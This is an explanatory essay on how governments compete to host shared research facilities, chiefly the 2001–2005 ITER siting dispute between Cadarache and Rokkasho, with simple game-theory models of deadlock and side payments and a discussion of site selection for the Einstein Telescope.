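# Choosing and compensating hosts for shared research facilities: ITER, other big-science projects and joint AI institutions

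## Why states compete to host shared research facilities

Some research facilities, such as large particle accelerators and fusion reactors, cost more than any one government will pay, so governments build them by pooling money, components and staff. Every partner then has a claim on the results, but the machine can usually stand in only one place, and some of the benefits stay there, including the building work, the salaries and the scientists who move nearby. Partners who have agreed on everything else, even the engineering design, can still quarrel over the site. A working group of ESFRI (2009), the European forum that plans such facilities, attributed the rivalry to the host's reputation and the economic effect on its region, and warned that each additional candidate increases the risk of delay.

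The best-known contest of this kind was over ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France. It is meant to show that fusion, the process that heats the Sun, can supply power on an industrial scale. According to US ITER, which manages the American contribution, the target is to produce up to 500 megawatts of fusion power for hundreds of seconds, ten times the heating power that goes into the fuel. Seven members pay for it: China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. By late November 2026 engineers had installed seven of the nine modules that form the reactor's ring, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). Full scientific operation is scheduled for the mid-2030s, according to Xinhua's *La Chine s'impose comme l'un des leaders mondiaux de la fusion* (2026).

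France is ITER's *host state*, the country where the facility stands. The *host party*, the project member responsible for the host's obligations, including its share of the cost, is Euratom, the European atomic energy community, which acts for the whole European Union. *In-kind contributions*, which are finished components, buildings or staff instead of money, make up nine-tenths of what members contribute, according to ITER Organization's *ITER Members*. Each member delivers its contribution through a *domestic agency*. Europe's is Fusion for Energy, in Barcelona. A member's *procurement share* is the part of the facility's components that its own industry supplies.

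### What the host gains and what it gives

The host country first gains construction contracts and jobs, because most building work has to be done on site. Once a facility is running, a good part of its central cash is also spent in the host country, according to the OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023), because local services and support staff are cheapest and easiest to find there. Scientists settle near the machine and train students. The host site also gains prestige. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, handles press relations for the experiments on its collider and expects credit for their results.

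That last observation comes from Anderson, Brock and colleagues (2013), in *Benefits to the U.S. from Physicists Working at Accelerators Overseas*, who mainly wanted to show how much a country can gain without being the host. American agencies spent $331 million on equipment and staff for the two largest detectors at CERN's collider, and almost all of it went to American manufacturers, laboratories and universities. Americans made up 20 percent of the scientific authors on one detector and 27 percent on the other, more than any other nation. The host had no special right to appoint anyone to the posts that run the experiments. Anderson and colleagues are physicists defending their own funding, but the spending figures are hard to dispute. Governments therefore compete only for what they would gain from having the facility at home beyond what a share in it elsewhere would give them. Influence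 over the science seems to be a small part of that difference, at least at CERN. It could be larger where working time is scarce and partners fix an *access share*, the part of that time, such as computing hours, reserved for one member.

In return, the host provides land, roads, a power supply and years of administrative work. ITER also needs a full nuclear licence, which only the authorities of the country where it stands can grant. *The International Linear Collider Technical Design Report* (2013) stated that the host of that proposed collider would also provide services like those CERN provides and secure the laboratory's status as an international organisation under the host's law. A *host agreement* sets out such duties and specifies which of the host's laws apply on the site. The host also pays more. Its *host premium* is the difference, in percentage points, between its share of the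 cost and the share it would pay if the facility were elsewhere. Europe pays 45.6 percent of ITER's construction cost, but its premium is smaller because it would also have paid part of the cost of a reactor in Japan.

Liability is harder to price. The OECD found that hosts carry most of the risks of a large facility and must make a long-term commitment. ITER's members have agreed to share the cost of dismantling the reactor, but if partners run short of money or fall out with one another, France will still have the site on its territory.

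### A measured estimate, and what it measures

Fusion for Energy commissioned a study of what its spending contributes to the European economy, and announced the results on 24 March 2026. *Fusion for Energy Impact on Europe's Economy and Industrial Competitiveness* (2026), by the Milan research institute CSIL with Trinomics and Cambridge Econometrics, covers 2018 to 2024, when spending totalled about €5.6 billion in 2024 prices. The team sorted the payments by country and industry and fed them into E3ME, a macroeconomic model that follows money through supply chains and the wages people spend. They then ran the model without the payments, under three assumptions about what governments would have done with the money. The differences appear below in billions of euros of gross value added, which is what an industry produces minus what it buys in.

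| If the money had instead been | EU and Switzerland, 2018–2024 | France, 2018–2024 | Germany, 2018–2024 | EU and Switzerland, forecast 2025–2039 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| saved | +5.95 | +3.8 | +0.33 | +9.88 |
| returned as tax cuts | +3.95 | +3.6 | −0.35 | +3.67 |
| put into general investment | +0.37 | +2.2 | −0.5 | −0.99 |

Fusion for Energy's own announcement, *Europe’s economy benefits from F4E activities according to new study* (2026), included the two European totals in the top row but none of the figures below them.

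The top row shows a gross effect. In that run of the model the €5.6 billion leaves the economy, so almost any way of spending it would register as a gain. The net gain, after subtracting what the next best use of the money would have produced, is very small. Compared with general investment, the European advantage is €0.37 billion over seven years, and the forecast to 2039 turns negative. CSIL considers the yearly differences so small that the two uses of the money are about equal.

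France does well in every row. Even compared with general investment, it is €2.2 billion ahead, while the rest of the area is about €1.8 billion behind in total, despite gains in Spain and Italy. Germany pays into the programme through the European budget and wins few of the contracts. Most of France's gain is therefore activity that other European countries would otherwise have had, so a government has much more reason to want the site than its partners have to pay for it.

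None of the three comparisons isolates the value of hosting, however. CSIL did not model the case that would, in which the same reactor is built in Japan while Europe still pays a share and European firms still make magnets. The contracts give a rough idea of how much spending would have moved with the site. Of the €3.12 billion that Fusion for Energy paid to contractors, 53 percent went on buildings, infrastructure and power supplies, which CSIL links to Europe's role as host, and firms in France received about 60 percent of all contract payments. The benefits to the firms are uncertain. In a survey answered by 61 of 266 suppliers, 77 percent reported better technical know-how, but a comparison of suppliers' accounts with those of similar companies found no statistically significant effect on turnover or assets within two years.

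### Who owns the facility

How much a host gains also depends on how the partners organise the project. In 1995 the OECD's Megascience Forum set out several organisational models for future accelerators. *TESLA Technical Design Report* (Richard, Schneider and colleagues, 2001) took up these models when it proposed a linear collider for the Hamburg laboratory DESY.

The simplest arrangement is a national laboratory with foreign contributions. One country decides to build, invites others to supply parts, and runs the machine itself. DESY's earlier collider HERA worked this way. The German federal government and the city-state of Hamburg paid 78 percent of the cost, not counting the laboratory's existing infrastructure, and collaborating countries delivered major pieces of hardware. There is little contest over the site because the project begins with a host. The drawback, according to the OECD,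 is that international participation stays limited.

The TESLA proposal would have made the facility the common property of the partners. Each partner would design and build particular components, then maintain and operate them throughout the project, largely by remote control from its own laboratory. The host laboratory would supply radiation safety, site management and guest services under contract. Richard and colleagues expected this arrangement to make the choice of site less critical. They had an interest in saying so, since DESY was offering to be the host, but they conceded that the host country would still take on special financial obligations. *Young Physicists' Forum* reports a poll at a meeting of particle physicists in which 40 percent, the largest group, preferred common ownership, although nobody had yet tried it for a very large project. Two European X-ray facilities are fairly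 close to this model. The ESRF in Grenoble was already running when the TESLA proposal appeared and served as an example for its voting rules. The European XFEL near Hamburg began operating in 2017. Each combines a company under national law with an agreement between governments. The OECD considers this form stable but vulnerable to its main member's problems, and some governments dislike paying fees to a company registered in another country.

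A treaty organisation has its own legal personality, and its member governments act through a council. The model is CERN, which spends the subscriptions its members pay. Such organisations last, though the OECD notes that they take very long to set up. ITER is also a treaty organisation. Its treaty bars members from leaving during construction, and the OECD says this is why Russia remained a member after invading Ukraine.

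ITER's finances look much more like those of a jointly owned project, because members contribute components instead of cash. This keeps the host from benefiting most from the other members' money. It also makes the reactor very difficult to manage, since its parts come from three continents, and this has caused delays. Under any of these models, the buildings and their upkeep stay with the host, so states always have something to compete for.

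### Two candidates and one site

Suppose two governments, A and B, each offer a site, and experts find both sites good enough, as they did for ITER. After paying its share of the costs, each government values hosting at 10, a facility on the rival's site at 6, and no facility at 0. Both would therefore much rather have the facility built on the rival's site than not built at all. Each year of deadlock reduces these values by 1 for each government, because design teams sit idle and research is postponed.

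If A concedes today, it gets 6 for certain. If it holds out for a year, it gets 9 should B give in meanwhile; otherwise A can concede then and get 5. Writing *p* for the probability that B gives in during the year, holding out is the better choice when

9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) > 6, that is, when *p* > 1/4.

In general, the threshold is the yearly loss from delay divided by the difference in value between hosting and not hosting, here 1/(10 − 6). A needs only a somewhat better than one-in-four chance that B will concede first, and B faces the same calculation about A. Each can therefore prefer another year of delay to conceding, although both would prefer either site to none.

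Game theorists call this a war of attrition. In the standard solution for evenly matched sides, each concedes at a rate of one quarter per year, which leaves the other indifferent between waiting and conceding. On average, the deadlock lasts two years and the two governments together lose 4, which is all the extra value of the site. Each ends up, on average, with the 6 it could have had on the first day.

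A government that convinces its rival it will never yield wins at once, because the rival's *p* falls to zero. Both governments therefore have reason to make public promises that would be embarrassing to break, and once both have done so, it is harder for either to concede. Delay may also look less harmful to the negotiators than it is. ESFRI warned that a whole scientific field can suffer when a siting decision takes too long, but the ministers who decide do not run the laboratories. If they feel only half the yearly cost of delay, the average deadlock in the example doubles to four years.

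One remedy is a *side payment*, which is money, work, posts or facilities given to a member so that it accepts a decision. If hosting is worth 10 to whichever government gets it and the other gets 6, a payment of 2 from the host leaves both with 8, and neither has a reason to care which of them hosts. In practice, each government knows only its own valuation and gains by exaggerating it. ESFRI advised negotiators to discuss compensation from the start, but the three countries competing to host the European Spallation Source, a neutron facility, could not find such a deal. Negotiations advanced in May 2009, when a clear majority of the countries that had committed money expressed a preference for Lund, in Sweden.

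The example also assumes that hosting is worth more than not hosting. If the premium and the liabilities push the value of hosting below 6, each government waits for the other to volunteer, and the project stalls. The International Linear Collider has been in a similar position. Physicists hoped to build it in Japan, but according to *The International Linear Collider* (2022), the Japanese government had not expressed interest in hosting it. A panel recommended shelving the question while laboratories continued to develop the technology.

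The European Union and Japan were the last two candidates to host ITER. The other four governments agreed to accept whatever the two could agree on, rather than settle the matter by majority. Japan gave up its site in 2005 in return for a side payment. The *Joint Paper*, attached to the Moscow declaration of 28 June 2005, lists what the host and the *non-host*, Japan, owe each other. The largest item was the *Broader Approach*, a set of fusion projects in Japan that Europe and Japan fund together.

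## The contest between Cadarache and Rokkasho, 2001–2005

### Four sites, all of them sound

Engineers from Europe, Japan, Russia and, until 1998, the United States designed ITER for a generic site, so for years no government had to say where it would stand. The first offer came in April 2001, when a group of Canadian industrialists and academics proposed Clarington, Ontario, next to the Darlington nuclear power plant. Jean Jacquinot, a French fusion physicist who took part in the negotiations, recalls in ITER's *28 June 2005* that the offer made the project more credible because it linked ITER to a particular place for the first time.

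The Canadian group had little government funding. Canada would join ITER only if Clarington won, and even then would pay only towards construction, according to a European Commission analysis that Times Higher Education reproduced as *Commission paper on cost to Europe of ITER fusion research project*. In the autumn of 2003 the federal government missed two dates for deciding whether to support the bid, as the fusion newsletter FPN reported in *ITER Parties Missing Milestones* (2003). The group withdrew that December.

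Spain formally offered Vandellòs, a nuclear site on the coast south of Tarragona, in April 2002. France proposed Cadarache, a nuclear research centre whose staff had been studying the idea since the mid-1990s. Japan's cabinet agreed to make an offer in May 2002 and chose Rokkasho, a village in Aomori prefecture, at the northern end of the main island. Rokkasho already had a uranium enrichment plant and a nuclear waste store. The government's science council had attached conditions, which Tsunematsu, a director at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, lists in *Experience of ITER Project and Site Selection*. The money had to come from the existing nuclear research budget, and what Japan got back had to balance what it paid.

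The negotiating parties then had a group of experts assess all four sites against one checklist. It covered land, cooling water, electricity, transport, natural hazards, licensing, the costs of running and dismantling the reactor, and even medical care in English and jobs for spouses. The experts finished in January 2003 and found every site sound. They noted that Cadarache had an experienced laboratory next door but was far from a dock, while Rokkasho had a dock and excellent ground but expensive electricity. They also noted that a railway line cut the Vandellòs site in two, and that the Canadian offer might leave the other parties paying for site preparation, which a host normally covers.

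The experts assessed whether ITER could be built at each site. Where a site had a weakness, they named a remedy and left the host to carry it out. They concluded that ITER could be built at any of the four sites, which gave the governments no ranking to work from.

### France or Spain

Europe had two of the four candidates and could put forward only one. Its research ministers agreed on a selection procedure in May 2003, over Spain's objections, and the Commission asked a group under David King, the British government's chief scientific adviser, to compare Cadarache and Vandellòs. The ITER Site Analysis Group (2003) found no significant differences in geology, transport, industry, licensing or public acceptance. The differences that seemed to matter were Cadarache's fusion specialists, who could help when construction ran into trouble, and Vandellòs's lower cost.

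Estimates of the cost gap between the French and Spanish sites depended on who had commissioned them. For the construction costs that the host side alone would pay, the French government's consultants put the gap at €34 million and the Spanish government's at €274 million. Studies for the European fusion programme put it between €127 million and €152 million. The group thought both national figures unrealistic. It also noted that Spain promised new money, while France planned to help pay for ITER by closing Tore Supra, its fusion experiment at Cadarache. The Commission had asked how to give Europe the best chance of winning. The group replied that either site would probably win, and left the choice to the ministers.

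They missed their September deadline. On 10 November the French research minister, Claudie Haigneré, said that the ministers could settle the question by majority vote later that month and that further delay would help rivals such as Japan (Agence Europe, 2003). On 26 November the ministers agreed unanimously to choose Cadarache and to give Spain the seat of Europe's domestic agency. CORDIS, the Commission's research news service, reported in *Council reaches a unanimous decision on Europe's ITER candidate site* that the Italian presidency and the Commission had worked hard to avoid a divisive vote.

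The agency, now called Fusion for Energy, brought offices and many jobs to Spain. Spain held out for about six months after the ministers had agreed on a procedure, a short time compared with the later dispute between Europe and Japan. It had less reason to hold out because the other ministers could have outvoted it, and because a second institution was available that did not need to be beside the reactor. In the wider ITER talks, no majority could impose a site, and the parties had not yet worked out what to offer the losing side.

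### Three against three

On 4 and 5 December 2003, officials met in Vienna and agreed on how to cover the full cost of ITER at either Cadarache or Rokkasho. The ITER parties' *Common Message from Preparatory Meeting for the Ministerial Meeting for ITER* (2003) says they were confident that ministers could now choose a site. The ministers of the six remaining parties met in Reston, near Washington, on 20 December. In a communiqué published with *International Fusion Power Effort Progressing, Abraham Says* (2003) by USINFO, the American government's information service, they called both sites "so excellent in fact that we need further evaluation". They gave the two candidates until the end of January to answer more questions. They also asked the project's engineers to explore a "broader project approach to fusion power", from which the Broader Approach later took its name.

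China and Russia supported Europe, and the United States and South Korea supported Japan. South Korea's support was not firm. FPN's *ITER Site Decision Delayed* (2003) mentions a news report that the country had moved to neutral during the day, and Physics Today's *ITER Impasse Illustrates Challenge of Site Selection* (2004) later quoted Gyung-Su Lee, the head of South Korea's national fusion centre, as saying that Korean researchers favoured Japan by a "slim margin". With three parties on each side, both candidates lobbied for a fourth, but a majority would not have been enough because the parties had to decide by consensus. One reason, according to AFP's *US backs Japanese site to host nuclear fusion project* (2004), was that all of them would have to pay. A government that was outvoted on the site could refuse to contribute.

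The early agreement on costs may have made the choice of site harder to settle. Barry Barish, an American physicist who was helping to plan a linear collider, told Physics Today that ITER was stuck because the parties had already agreed on everything else and had very little left to trade.

The two sides argued about the merits of the sites. Rokkasho is next to a port, whereas Cadarache is about 95 kilometres from one, and the French would have to widen roads and adapt bridges to get the heaviest components through. The largest magnet coils could not travel by road. Seven leading figures in the European fusion programme defended Cadarache, among them Carlos Alejaldre, who had presented the Spanish bid six months before. In *A world-wide collaboration based on ITER in Cadarache*, Alejaldre, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) pointed out that convoys were already going to carry Airbus A380 sections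 of similar size from Bordeaux to Toulouse, and that the international design team had chosen to make the coils on site. They were right about the coils, since the generic design included two buildings where the coils would be made and which would later hold the refrigeration plant. The IAEA's newsletter described this design alongside its *Common Message from Second Preparatory Meeting for Ministerial Meeting for ITER* (2004). A coastal site still gave the builders more choice about where to make the coils.

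Earthquakes were the main European argument against Rokkasho. *Compromise Deal Hinges on a Graceful Runner-Up* (*Science*, 2004) reported that, according to European supporters of Cadarache, China and even the United States were worried about them, but this is one candidate's account of what other governments thought. The IAEA's newsletter reported that the reactor building would most likely be placed on seismic isolation at both sites, and that the building design was acceptable in first calculations using data from each site. Earthquake risk would therefore affect the cost of the foundations but gave no reason to exclude either site. The joint assessment had noted that electricity was more expensive at Rokkasho, but it had not calculated how much this would add over twenty years of operation.

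Living conditions were harder to put a price on. Rokkasho is remote and snowy, and one European researcher told Science that they would not take a family there. Alejaldre and colleagues called a remote site an "insurmountable drawback" for recruiting staff. The mayor of Rokkasho was planning an international school. Lee pointed out that Koreans had more in common with the Japanese than with Europeans, so Rokkasho seemed less remote to them. Steve Cowley, a fusion physicist in California, doubted that any of this would matter much in ten years, when scientists could follow the experiments over the internet.

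### The American preference and the war in Iraq

On 9 January 2004 the American energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, told business leaders in Tokyo that Rokkasho was technically the superior site, citing the port, Japan's engineering skill and the local welcome. It was the first time the United States had publicly taken a side. The French prime minister, Jean-Pierre Raffarin, suggested that Europe could build its own reactor. Many people in France believed the American government wanted to punish France for opposing the invasion of Iraq the year before.

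The idea that the Iraq war influenced the American position predates the American endorsement. In May 2003, while the United States officially favoured no site, Davis (2003), in *Iraq divisions may affect reactor siting*, predicted that the war would hurt France's bid and help Spain's. After Abraham's speech, Le Monde (2004) attributed the charge that Washington was punishing France to unnamed "certain French leaders", and added that Japan had agreed to send soldiers to Iraq. New Scientist's *Nuclear fusion row going critical* (2004) attributed it to critics. By August, Physics Today reported that Europeans widely saw the American position as revenge. Onishi (2004), in *Choose Me, Japan and France Say as They Court Big Fusion Project*, described a somewhat different theory in the French press, that Washington was repaying Japan for its support, and reported that American and Japanese officials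 rejected it.

None of these reports quotes an American official or document in support of the charge. Their only evidence is that the three governments behind Rokkasho had backed the war, or at least American policy, while France, Russia and China had opposed it. With only six parties, this pattern is a weak basis for it. Japan and Europe were naturally going to support their own sites, and South Korea had its own reasons to prefer a neighbour. The European Union does not fit the pattern neatly either, because Spain and Britain had supported the war but backed Cadarache after November 2003. The charge could have been tested if Europe had chosen Vandellòs instead of Cadarache. An American government intent on punishing France would have had no reason to oppose the Spanish site, whereas one concerned about ports or about Japan might still have backed Rokkasho.

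Another theory, which Physics Today found more common among scientists, was that the United States backed Japan's site to improve its own chances of hosting the next linear collider, which would also cost billions. No one produced direct evidence for that theory either. The more modest claim that the choice was political has better support. Ronald Parker, a former deputy director of ITER, told New Scientist that no scientists were being consulted about the merits of the two locations. Later in January the president's science adviser, John Marburger, called the American view a preliminary assessment that further technical data might change, which is hard to reconcile with Abraham's confident speech. On this evidence, reward, revenge and the collider all remain possible motives.

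### What the experts could settle

Europe and Japan answered about thirty technical questions in January 2004. When officials from the six parties met in Vienna on 21 February, they felt that both had answered adequately, according to FPN's *ITER Saga Continues* (2004), and none changed sides. They asked a meeting of experts to consider nine topics, including transport, earthquakes, licensing, coil manufacture, cost, climate and living conditions.

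The experts met on 12 and 13 March but published nothing, and the joint technical talks ended with that meeting. According to an informal summary in the IAEA's *ITER Update* (2004), the delegations disagreed about its purpose. Some had come for a discussion detailed enough for each government to form its own judgement, and they were satisfied. Others had expected a joint written comparison of the two sites on all nine points, and they regretted that there was none.

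The delegations could not agree to produce a written comparison of the sites, perhaps because it would probably have favored one side. A comparison would not have settled the contest anyway, because the governments disagreed about questions that technical experts could not answer. Experts could work out how many bridges the French would have to strengthen and what loads an earthquake would put on a building, but not how to weigh the bridge work against a milder winter, or whether Asia should have a turn at hosting a large international laboratory.

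Two technical meetings in January produced three useful ideas for a second facility: a remote centre for simulation and data analysis, an upgrade of an existing fusion machine, and a new centre for power-plant engineering. Each candidate liked the idea of giving one of these to the other. European officials told Science that Rokkasho would be an ideal place for a materials test facility, because such a facility would need far fewer staff than ITER. A Japanese official was equally happy to divide the project as long as the reactor came to Japan.

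The candidates then competed over how much they would pay. According to The Daily Yomiuri (2004), the European side suggested during the spring that Japan could have the reactor if it paid more towards related facilities in France, and Japan's governing party urged ministers to pay. In June, CORDIS reported in *EU prepares strategy to secure ITER for Europe* that Japan had offered an extra 100 billion yen, about €750 million. Europe matched the offer. The two candidates presented their positions in Vienna on 18 June, and all six parties then described them as "essentially symmetrical" in their *Common Message from 3rd Preparatory Meeting for ITER Decision Making* (2004).

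Europe and Japan were now promising each other similar side payments, but both still wanted to host the reactor. Either the payments were still too small to make losing the site as attractive as winning it, or each side expected the other to concede first.

### From two bids to two roles

Japan then submitted a written proposal, on 9 September 2004, on the roles of "the Host and the non-Host". Until then the two governments had been comparing bids, and each improvement to one bid gave the other side a reason to improve its own. Now they could negotiate the contents of two packages before deciding who would take which. A government that may end up with either package has some reason to make both fair. The Joint Paper of 2005 used the same method and left the assignment of roles to the accompanying declaration.

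Talks on these lines went well enough for Reuters to report incorrectly on 8 November, citing an unnamed European source, that Japan had already conceded. The six parties met in Vienna the next day, heard that Europe and Japan were still discussing the balance between the roles, and left without choosing a site.

Europe then increased the pressure. On 16 November the European Commission (2004) proposed a new negotiating mandate, which the member states adopted on 26 November. Europe still aimed first to build at Cadarache with all six parties, and Japan could expect a special partnership and European money for fusion research in Japan. If that failed, Europe would build at Cadarache anyway "in the broadest possible partnership". In practice this meant with China and Russia, as confirmed in a later account by ITER, which calls the proposal "part threat, part actual prospect". France signalled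 that it might double its contribution.

European politicians had made such threats before. When Raffarin did so in January, the Commission's spokesman called a purely European reactor feasible but undesirable. The November threat differed in having a formal mandate from the member states, two prospective partners and an offer of extra French money. Even so, going ahead without Japan, South Korea and the United States would have left Europe and its partners to find about €1.4 billion of an estimated €4.57 billion construction cost, based on the 10 percent that each of the three would pay under the final agreement. The project would also have lost their expertise.

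Tokyo objected to these methods, and Europe offered talks on a "privileged partnership" but did not withdraw its threat. In March 2005 it gave Japan until June to reach a deal, according to AFP's *EU Gives Japan Until June To Reach Deal On Nuclear Project* (2005). On 12 April the European research commissioner, Janez Potočnik, and the Japanese science minister, Nariaki Nakayama, said they were trying to reach a decision before the July G8 summit.

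Senior officials from the two sides met in Geneva at the start of May. On 5 May the French research minister, François d'Aubert, announced a "technical agreement" that could lead Japan to give up its bid, and said a conclusion was close. The next day Toichi Sakata, a senior official at the Japanese science ministry, said that no site had been chosen and that Japan had never proposed anything suggesting it would concede. Japan was considering a diplomatic protest, according to CORDIS's *France and Japan disagree over outcome of ITER meeting*.

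Both men could have been telling the truth. Agence Europe's *Japanese and Europeans move forward toward agreement* (2005) described the Geneva agreement as covering the division of roles, which leaves open who fills them. D'Aubert described what he expected to happen next, while Sakata described what Japan had agreed to so far. Each also had an audience at home. During France's referendum campaign on the European constitution, President Jacques Chirac surprised even the Commission by saying that France was about to win ITER. The Japanese government had to consider Aomori prefecture. According to a newspaper report cited in AFP's *Japan To Ask EU To 'Joint Host' Revolutionary Nuclear Reactor* (2005), the prefecture might refuse to store spent nuclear fuel if the government openly abandoned Rokkasho, so Japan would ask for the title of joint host.

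In the third week of June, Japan told Europe that it would give up the reactor. The Joint Paper was complete and the other four governments had copies by the time the ministers met in Moscow on 28 June, as the Russian Federation's statement at the meeting (2005) shows. The ministers' main task was to name the host and the non-host. The ITER parties' *Joint Declaration* placed ITER at Cadarache, with Euratom as the host and Japan as the non-host. Nakayama said Japan was both sad and happy.

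### Why Japan conceded

Some Japanese scientists had never wanted the reactor. Masatoshi Koshiba, a Nobel laureate in physics, called on the government to drop its bid because he thought fusion unsafe and too expensive, and others feared that hosting would take money from their own fields. Before the deadlock, someone involved in the negotiations for Europe had predicted that Japan would not hold out for Rokkasho, because it did not seem ready to spend much. The prediction had proved wrong by 2004, as Japan had raised its offer with the governing party's support. The same person told Physics Today that year that Japan's attitude had changed once the United States started pushing. French scientists had similar worries about their budgets, so these doubts do not explain why Japan was the one to give way. Aomori's influence made it harder for Japan to concede.

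Yasuo Shimomura, the Japanese leader of ITER's international team, gave the most direct explanation of why Japan conceded. He said in Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005) that Japan "really wants to promote ITER" and that further delay would have harmed the project and fusion research in general. There were good grounds for this fear. A week before the Moscow meeting, a US Senate committee had proposed cutting $28 million from ITER's funding and complained that there was still no site, according to AIP's *ITER Siting Decision Clears One Important Obstacle in Congress* (2005). Raymond Orbach, who represented the United States in Moscow, admitted that he had worried Congress would see the stalemate as permanent. But Europe wanted ITER just as much, so fear of losing the project explains why someone had to concede by about 2005, but not why Japan did.

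Europe's threat to go ahead with fewer partners put it in a different position from Japan. Suppose, in the earlier example, that Europe values a reactor at home with only China and Russia as partners at 7. It would then never concede, because a reactor in Japan would bring it only 6. Japan would be left with 0 if Europe went ahead, so it should immediately accept the 6 it would get from joining a reactor in Europe. Japan had no comparable threat. A newspaper reported in February 2004 that Japan might start its own fusion project, but an official denied it the same day. The timing also fits this explanation, since Japan gave way in the month Europe had set as the limit. According to ITER's own later account, the proposal to go ahead with fewer partners had a sobering effect.

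A fully convincing threat, however, would have made compensation unnecessary, and Europe conceded a great deal. It put up half the money for joint projects in Japan, gave up some of its own industrial work on the reactor and backed a Japanese candidate for the top post. Europe evidently doubted that the threat would be enough, or valued having Japan, the United States and South Korea in the project more than its public statements suggested. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) attributes the breakthrough to agreement on the two roles and does not mention the threat, which is unsurprising because the threat came from the European side. Nakayama defended the outcome by telling reporters that the terms gave Japan a status that amounted to "being a secondary host", according to AFP's *ITER Deal Brings A Welcome End To Divisive Talks* (2005).

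Japan had turned down a large European offer in June 2004, so compensation alone does not explain the result either. Over the following year, the package for the non-host grew from money for other facilities into a larger role in ITER itself, and Europe obtained a mandate to build without Japan. Most likely, that option decided which side gave way, and the compensation allowed a Japanese minister to concede publicly. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because Europe introduced both on the same day, 26 November 2004.

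## Running a site competition

ITER's partners agreed on their site requirements in January 2000, more than a year before anyone offered a site. They did not agree on how to choose if several sites met the requirements, and in 2003 their experts found that all four candidate sites did. In a well-prepared competition, the governments first settle both the criteria and the decision rule. They then screen out unsuitable sites, have independent experts review the rest, collect binding financial offers and decide.

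The OECD's Global Science Forum, where research officials from member countries meet, has a standard version of this procedure, which ESFRI described in 2009. Interested governments negotiate a list of criteria, and the secretariat calls for bids. A small committee of neutral experts recommends a site, and the governments decide, usually by majority vote. The forum helped set up a biodiversity data facility in Copenhagen, a neuroinformatics office in Stockholm and an earthquake-risk foundation in Pavia. None of them needed a large machine, so the losing bidders gave up little. European governments are now trying a similar procedure for a machine that will cost billions.

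### The Einstein Telescope and its candidates

European physicists want to build the Einstein Telescope about 250 metres underground to observe gravitational waves, the ripples in space from colliding black holes. *Einstein telescope debate* (Vels, 2026) describes how laser beams would travel along separate arms, bounce off mirrors and normally cancel out when they meet. A passing wave would change the length of the arms very slightly, letting some light through. Earthquakes and human activity also move the mirrors, so the telescope needs exceptionally quiet ground.

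Three regions want to host the Einstein Telescope. Starckx compares their geology in *Physicists set to decide location for next-generation Einstein Telescope*. The Sardinian site, near the disused Sos Enattos mine, lies on a very stable tectonic plate in a thinly populated area. The Meuse–Rhine region, where Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands meet, has hard rock under a soft layer that dampens vibrations from traffic and industry, but nobody had mapped the rock properly. Lusatia, in the German state of Saxony, has dry granite that mining surveys charted decades ago. Lusatia joined the contest last, and the governments confirmed its candidacy in June 2025, according to Nikhef's *Lausitz in Saxony officially a third candidate location for the Einstein Telescope* (2025).

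Those governments meet in a Board of Governmental Representatives, which Cimino and Smoor's *The ET-BGR* describes as an informal forerunner of the telescope's future council. Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands are among its nine members. Germany, which has one candidate site and part of another, is only an observer. The board will choose the location in 2027, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Einstein Telescope Collaboration*. Belga's *Flanders and Saxony sign cooperation deal on Einstein Telescope bid* instead says that a scientific committee with no ties to the candidates will decide. That is probably a misunderstanding, since Italian and Dutch sources both name the board.

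### Criteria and a decision rule

Governments should fix the criteria early because the weights can determine the winner. Suppose experts score one site 9 out of 10 for quiet ground and 5 for its surroundings, and another site 6 and 9. If *w* is the weight on quiet ground, the first site wins when

9*w* + 5(1 − *w*) > 6*w* + 9(1 − *w*), that is, when *w* > 4/7.

The committee chooses the second site if it sets *w* at 0.5 and the first if it sets *w* at 0.6. If members debate *w* after they know the candidates, they are also debating which site wins, whereas beforehand they can only debate how much quiet ground matters to the science.

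The Einstein Telescope's governments were late to set their site criteria. The project's 2021 proposal for the ESFRI roadmap already mentioned two candidate sites, but the board's working group on criteria was still drafting its weights in the spring of 2026. *EU activities on the Einstein Telescope*, a set of January 2026 slides from Nikhef, the Dutch institute that coordinates the Meuse–Rhine bid, sets out how to influence the subgroup on scientific requirements. Nikhef wanted to reduce the importance of Newtonian noise, which disturbs the mirrors when moving ground slightly changes the local pull of gravity. It argued that this noise will not limit the telescope for many years and that engineers will by then have better ways to subtract it. Nikhef also wanted to stress long-term stability. Sardinia is quieter now, but its hard rock would carry vibrations from any new wind turbine or mine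 straight down to the detector.

These arguments may well be correct, and the other candidates have good reason to prepare their own. Four of the nine people listed for that subgroup came from Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Excluding them would have deprived the group of some of the people who know the sites best. The board made Andrew Harrison, who represents none of these countries, chair of the whole working group. *News from the Working Group on Site Selection Procedure and Criteria* (Harrison, 2026) states that the group aims to make the weighting as quantitative as possible and to prescribe what evidence bidders must submit and how others will check it. That limits how far a bidder can exaggerate a claim, though it does little about the weights themselves.

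Some governments have chosen a site without using a list of criteria. After six site proposals for the ESRF X-ray source had failed, France and Germany agreed in October 1984 to build it in Grenoble. They offered to pay 68 percent of the construction cost and invited others to join. ESFRI concluded that a list of site criteria had been neither necessary nor relevant. Choosing a site this way saves a lot of time, but it only works if two governments can pay for most of the facility themselves.

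The decision rule deserves as much care as the criteria, particularly when governments must choose a design along with a site, because the rule can change the winner even when no government changes its preferences. The Einstein Telescope, for example, could be a single triangle or a pair of L-shaped detectors in two places. Suppose nine governments vote once on three complete bids. Four prefer a triangle in the Meuse–Rhine region, three prefer Ls in Sardinia and Lusatia, and two prefer Ls in Sardinia and the Meuse–Rhine region. The triangle wins with four votes, although five governments want two Ls. If the same nine vote on the shape first, two Ls win by five to four. In the second vote, on where to put them, the four who wanted the triangle would presumably favour the pair that includes the Meuse–Rhine region, which would then win by six to three.

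In May 2026 Harrison expected a single call for bids that left both the site and the shape open, and the working group still had to write the decision procedure. Cimino and Smoor say that the board seeks consensus on that procedure. Consensus protects each government from a result it would refuse to pay for, but it gives every bidder a veto, as the ITER deadlock showed. A majority vote is faster and works best if the governments accept it before they know whether they will be in the minority. They can combine the two by seeking consensus until a fixed date and then voting. If they choose the rule after the bids are in, each will favour the one that helps its own candidate.

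### Minimum requirements

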